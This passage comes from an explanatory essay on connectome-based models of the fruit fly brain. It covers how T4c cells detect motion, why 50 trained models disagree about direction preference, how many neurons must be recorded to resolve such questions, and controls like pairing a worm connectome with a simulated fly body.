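The level of detail in the connectome mattered too. Trained models that included only the connections between cell types made poor predictions. Data on which individual cells connect, and whether they excite or inhibit, was enough to predict that a neuron prefers some direction, but not which direction.

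The models also suggest how T4c, the subtype that responds most to upward motion, detects it. The cell receives fast excitation from the center of its patch of the image and slower inhibition from just above the center. Suppose an edge takes 50 milliseconds to move between these two points, and the inhibition arrives 50 milliseconds late. An edge moving up excites the cell at once, and the inhibition comes 100 milliseconds later, too late to stop the response. An edge moving down reaches the upper point first, so the inhibition and excitation arrive together and cancel. Experiments on real T4 cells had found the same arrangement of fast excitation and delayed inhibition.

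The models wrongly predicted that the voltage of Tm4, which provides input to T5, would rise in response to a bright flash, when in real flies it falls. They also leave out neuromodulators and electrical synapses, through which current passes directly between cells.

Like the pulse speed that Hodgkin and Huxley calculated, these predictions are better evidence for the model than a fit to existing data. But the circuit is one of the best understood in any brain, and the researchers knew which task to train the model on. For many other circuits, nobody knows the task. Checking one of the model's new predictions would be a better test. For example, it predicts that a cell type called TmY3 responds to moving bright edges. TmY3 receives no input from neurons already known to detect motion, so it may belong to a separate pathway.

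### Fifty models and three answers

When Lappalainen and colleagues compared the T4c cells across all 50 models, they found three groups:

| Preferred direction of T4c in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Up, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The models in which T4c prefers the wrong direction did only 0.4 percent worse at the task than those in which it prefers the correct one. Task performance is still of some use, since models with lower errors tended to have more realistic neurons. But a researcher who didn't already know which direction T4c prefers would have had little reason to rule out the incorrect models.

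The groups differ in two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4c from opposite sides. In real flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. In the models with the wrong preference, these responses are swapped. A bright edge then triggers the delayed inhibition from the other side, so the detector prefers the opposite direction.

A recording from T4c would therefore also settle how Mi4 and Mi9 respond. This is a practical reason to keep several models, since a single model would not have shown that T4c was worth recording.

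### How many neurons to record

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how often the wiring leaves such questions unanswered. They simulated pairs of networks with the same wiring. One network, the teacher, stood in for a brain, and the other, the student, did not share the properties of its individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the rest.

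The wiring alone often wasn't enough to predict neural activity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a talk on the same theory, Beiran explains that networks with the same connectome can do the same task with different activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Without the wiring, matching the recorded neurons didn't help the student network predict the others.

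The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of separate patterns needed to describe what all the neurons do together. Suppose a thousand neurons track the direction a fly is facing, and each one's activity is some mixture of the sine and cosine of that angle. Two patterns then describe all thousand neurons, and the same two would still be enough if there were another thousand of the same kind. The theory can also identify which neurons to record first.

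Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested this on networks with the wiring of two real circuits, one that controls movement in fly larvae and one that tracks heading in adults. The results are encouraging for anyone modeling a large brain, but the teachers were also simulations, so a student could in principle match its teacher exactly. A model of a living brain is always somewhat misspecified.

Some questions also call for an intervention. Grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are, fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation in grid cells* points out that a connectome can't show whether a network produces this pattern itself or amplifies one it receives from elsewhere. Disturbing the network and watching how the pattern changes could show which it does.

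### A fly in Minecraft and a worm in a fly's body

The male connectome prompted many amateur simulations. Within two days of its publication, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to connect it to a virtual fly in the video game Minecraft, 新智元 reports. Other people posted videos of fly brains that seemed to play the shooter Doom or the rhythm game Beat Saber.

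Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations with available source code didn't include a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that it had been trained too heavily on one song and failed on others. It also made little use of what the fly saw.

Scientific models can mislead in the same way. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three co-authors (2026) deliberately built an absurd one. They connected the nervous system of a nematode worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. Signals from the body went into the worm's connectome, and an artificial neural network learned to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one.

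The researchers call their pairing of a worm's brain with a fly's body biologically meaningless. The trained network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs was flexible enough to produce good walking from the wrong brain. So if a fly's body walks when connected to a fly's connectome, that isn't evidence that the connectome is doing what it does in the animal. A simple control would be to swap in the wrong connectome and see whether the behavior gets worse.

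Lappalainen and colleagues' model does better by this standard. Their additional network was also trained, but they judged the model by its predictions of how individual cell types respond, and they showed that these predictions got worse when they removed details of the wiring.

How much the wiring matters also depends on what a model is meant to predict. According to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), the overall response of a larva's brain depends on how many connections its neurons have and how strong those connections are. The exact wiring determines how inputs travel through the brain and which patterns of activity occur in the mushroom body, a center for learning. A model could therefore get the overall response right even if many of its connections were in the wrong places.

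### Does a larger system have to be more ambiguous?

A simple count supports the essay's view that it does. Suppose a brain consists of 20 circuits, and the available data leave two possible mechanisms for each. The whole brain then has 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible descriptions. With 40 circuits there are about a trillion. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that realistic models of networks of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connections.

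But the number of descriptions grows much faster than the number of experiments needed to choose among them. If each circuit can be tested separately, 20 yes-or-no experiments are enough to find the right description among a million, and 40 are enough for a trillion. Even fewer can be enough when circuits share cells or affect one another, as in the T4c example, because one recording may test several circuits.

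Experiments can help determine whether circuits can be tested separately. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyzes a model of the fly's brain and finds that small, largely independent groups of neurons describe its activity best. In the model, stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. If real brains work this way, biologists could divide the problem into manageable pieces. But analyses of the wiring alone have found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could allow signals to spread widely. The paper leaves the question of how far signals spread to future experiments on living flies.

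Richer data also narrow the choice. FlyWire's 139,255 neurons could form about 19 billion one-way connections, but at most about 0.3 percent of these exist, because there are only some 50 million synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues tested whether sparse wiring makes the activity of individual neurons easier to predict, using artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They gave each model the wiring of a known network, trained it on the same task, and compared the activity of neurons in the two. When 10 percent of the possible connections existed, the typical correlation between model and original was 0.85. At 80 percent it was 0.38, because the model had to learn many more connection strengths. When the models also had rough measurements of those strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

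*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, by Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, provides evidence from optogenetic interventions, in which experimenters use light to switch selected neurons on or off. Models of the cortex with biological constraints predicted the effects of these interventions better than standard neural networks did. The constraints helped in conditions the models hadn't been trained on, where models that fit the same recordings are most likely to disagree.

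Researchers can sometimes infer a cell's likely function directly from the map. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system to predict that they detect the orientation of lines and edges. The arrangement of their inputs suggests this because a cell that collects signals from a row of neighboring columns should respond best to a line along that row. Researchers can test the prediction by recording from those cells.

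So ambiguity doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the size of the brain. The more serious difficulty is that a larger model has more places where something important may be missing, such as a neuromodulator that matters only when the fly is hungry. More wiring data won't reveal what is missing. It is also unclear which fly a model describes. The male connectome comes from a single animal, and comparing it with female data revealed 262 cell types found only in males, according to 新智元. If flies of the same sex also differ in the properties of their neurons, as crabs do, one set of parameters can't be correct for all of them.

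A unique model might not provide much understanding either. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether foundation models, large networks trained to predict brain responses, will help explain how brains work. The Transmitter has also published the argument that researchers may only add a model they can't understand to a brain they can't understand. This objection is weaker against connectome-based models, because each simulated neuron corresponds to a real one that biologists can record or silence. But researchers would still need a shorter explanation than a list of what 139,255 neurons do.

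Macke, Gedon and Wahl think AI's task here is to compare rival explanations and find experiments that would tell them apart. For the motion detector, people could do this by sorting 50 models and noticing that they differed on which direction of motion T4c responds to. A model of the whole brain would have thousands of cell types to compare, and the most informative recording might be from a cell nobody had thought to study.
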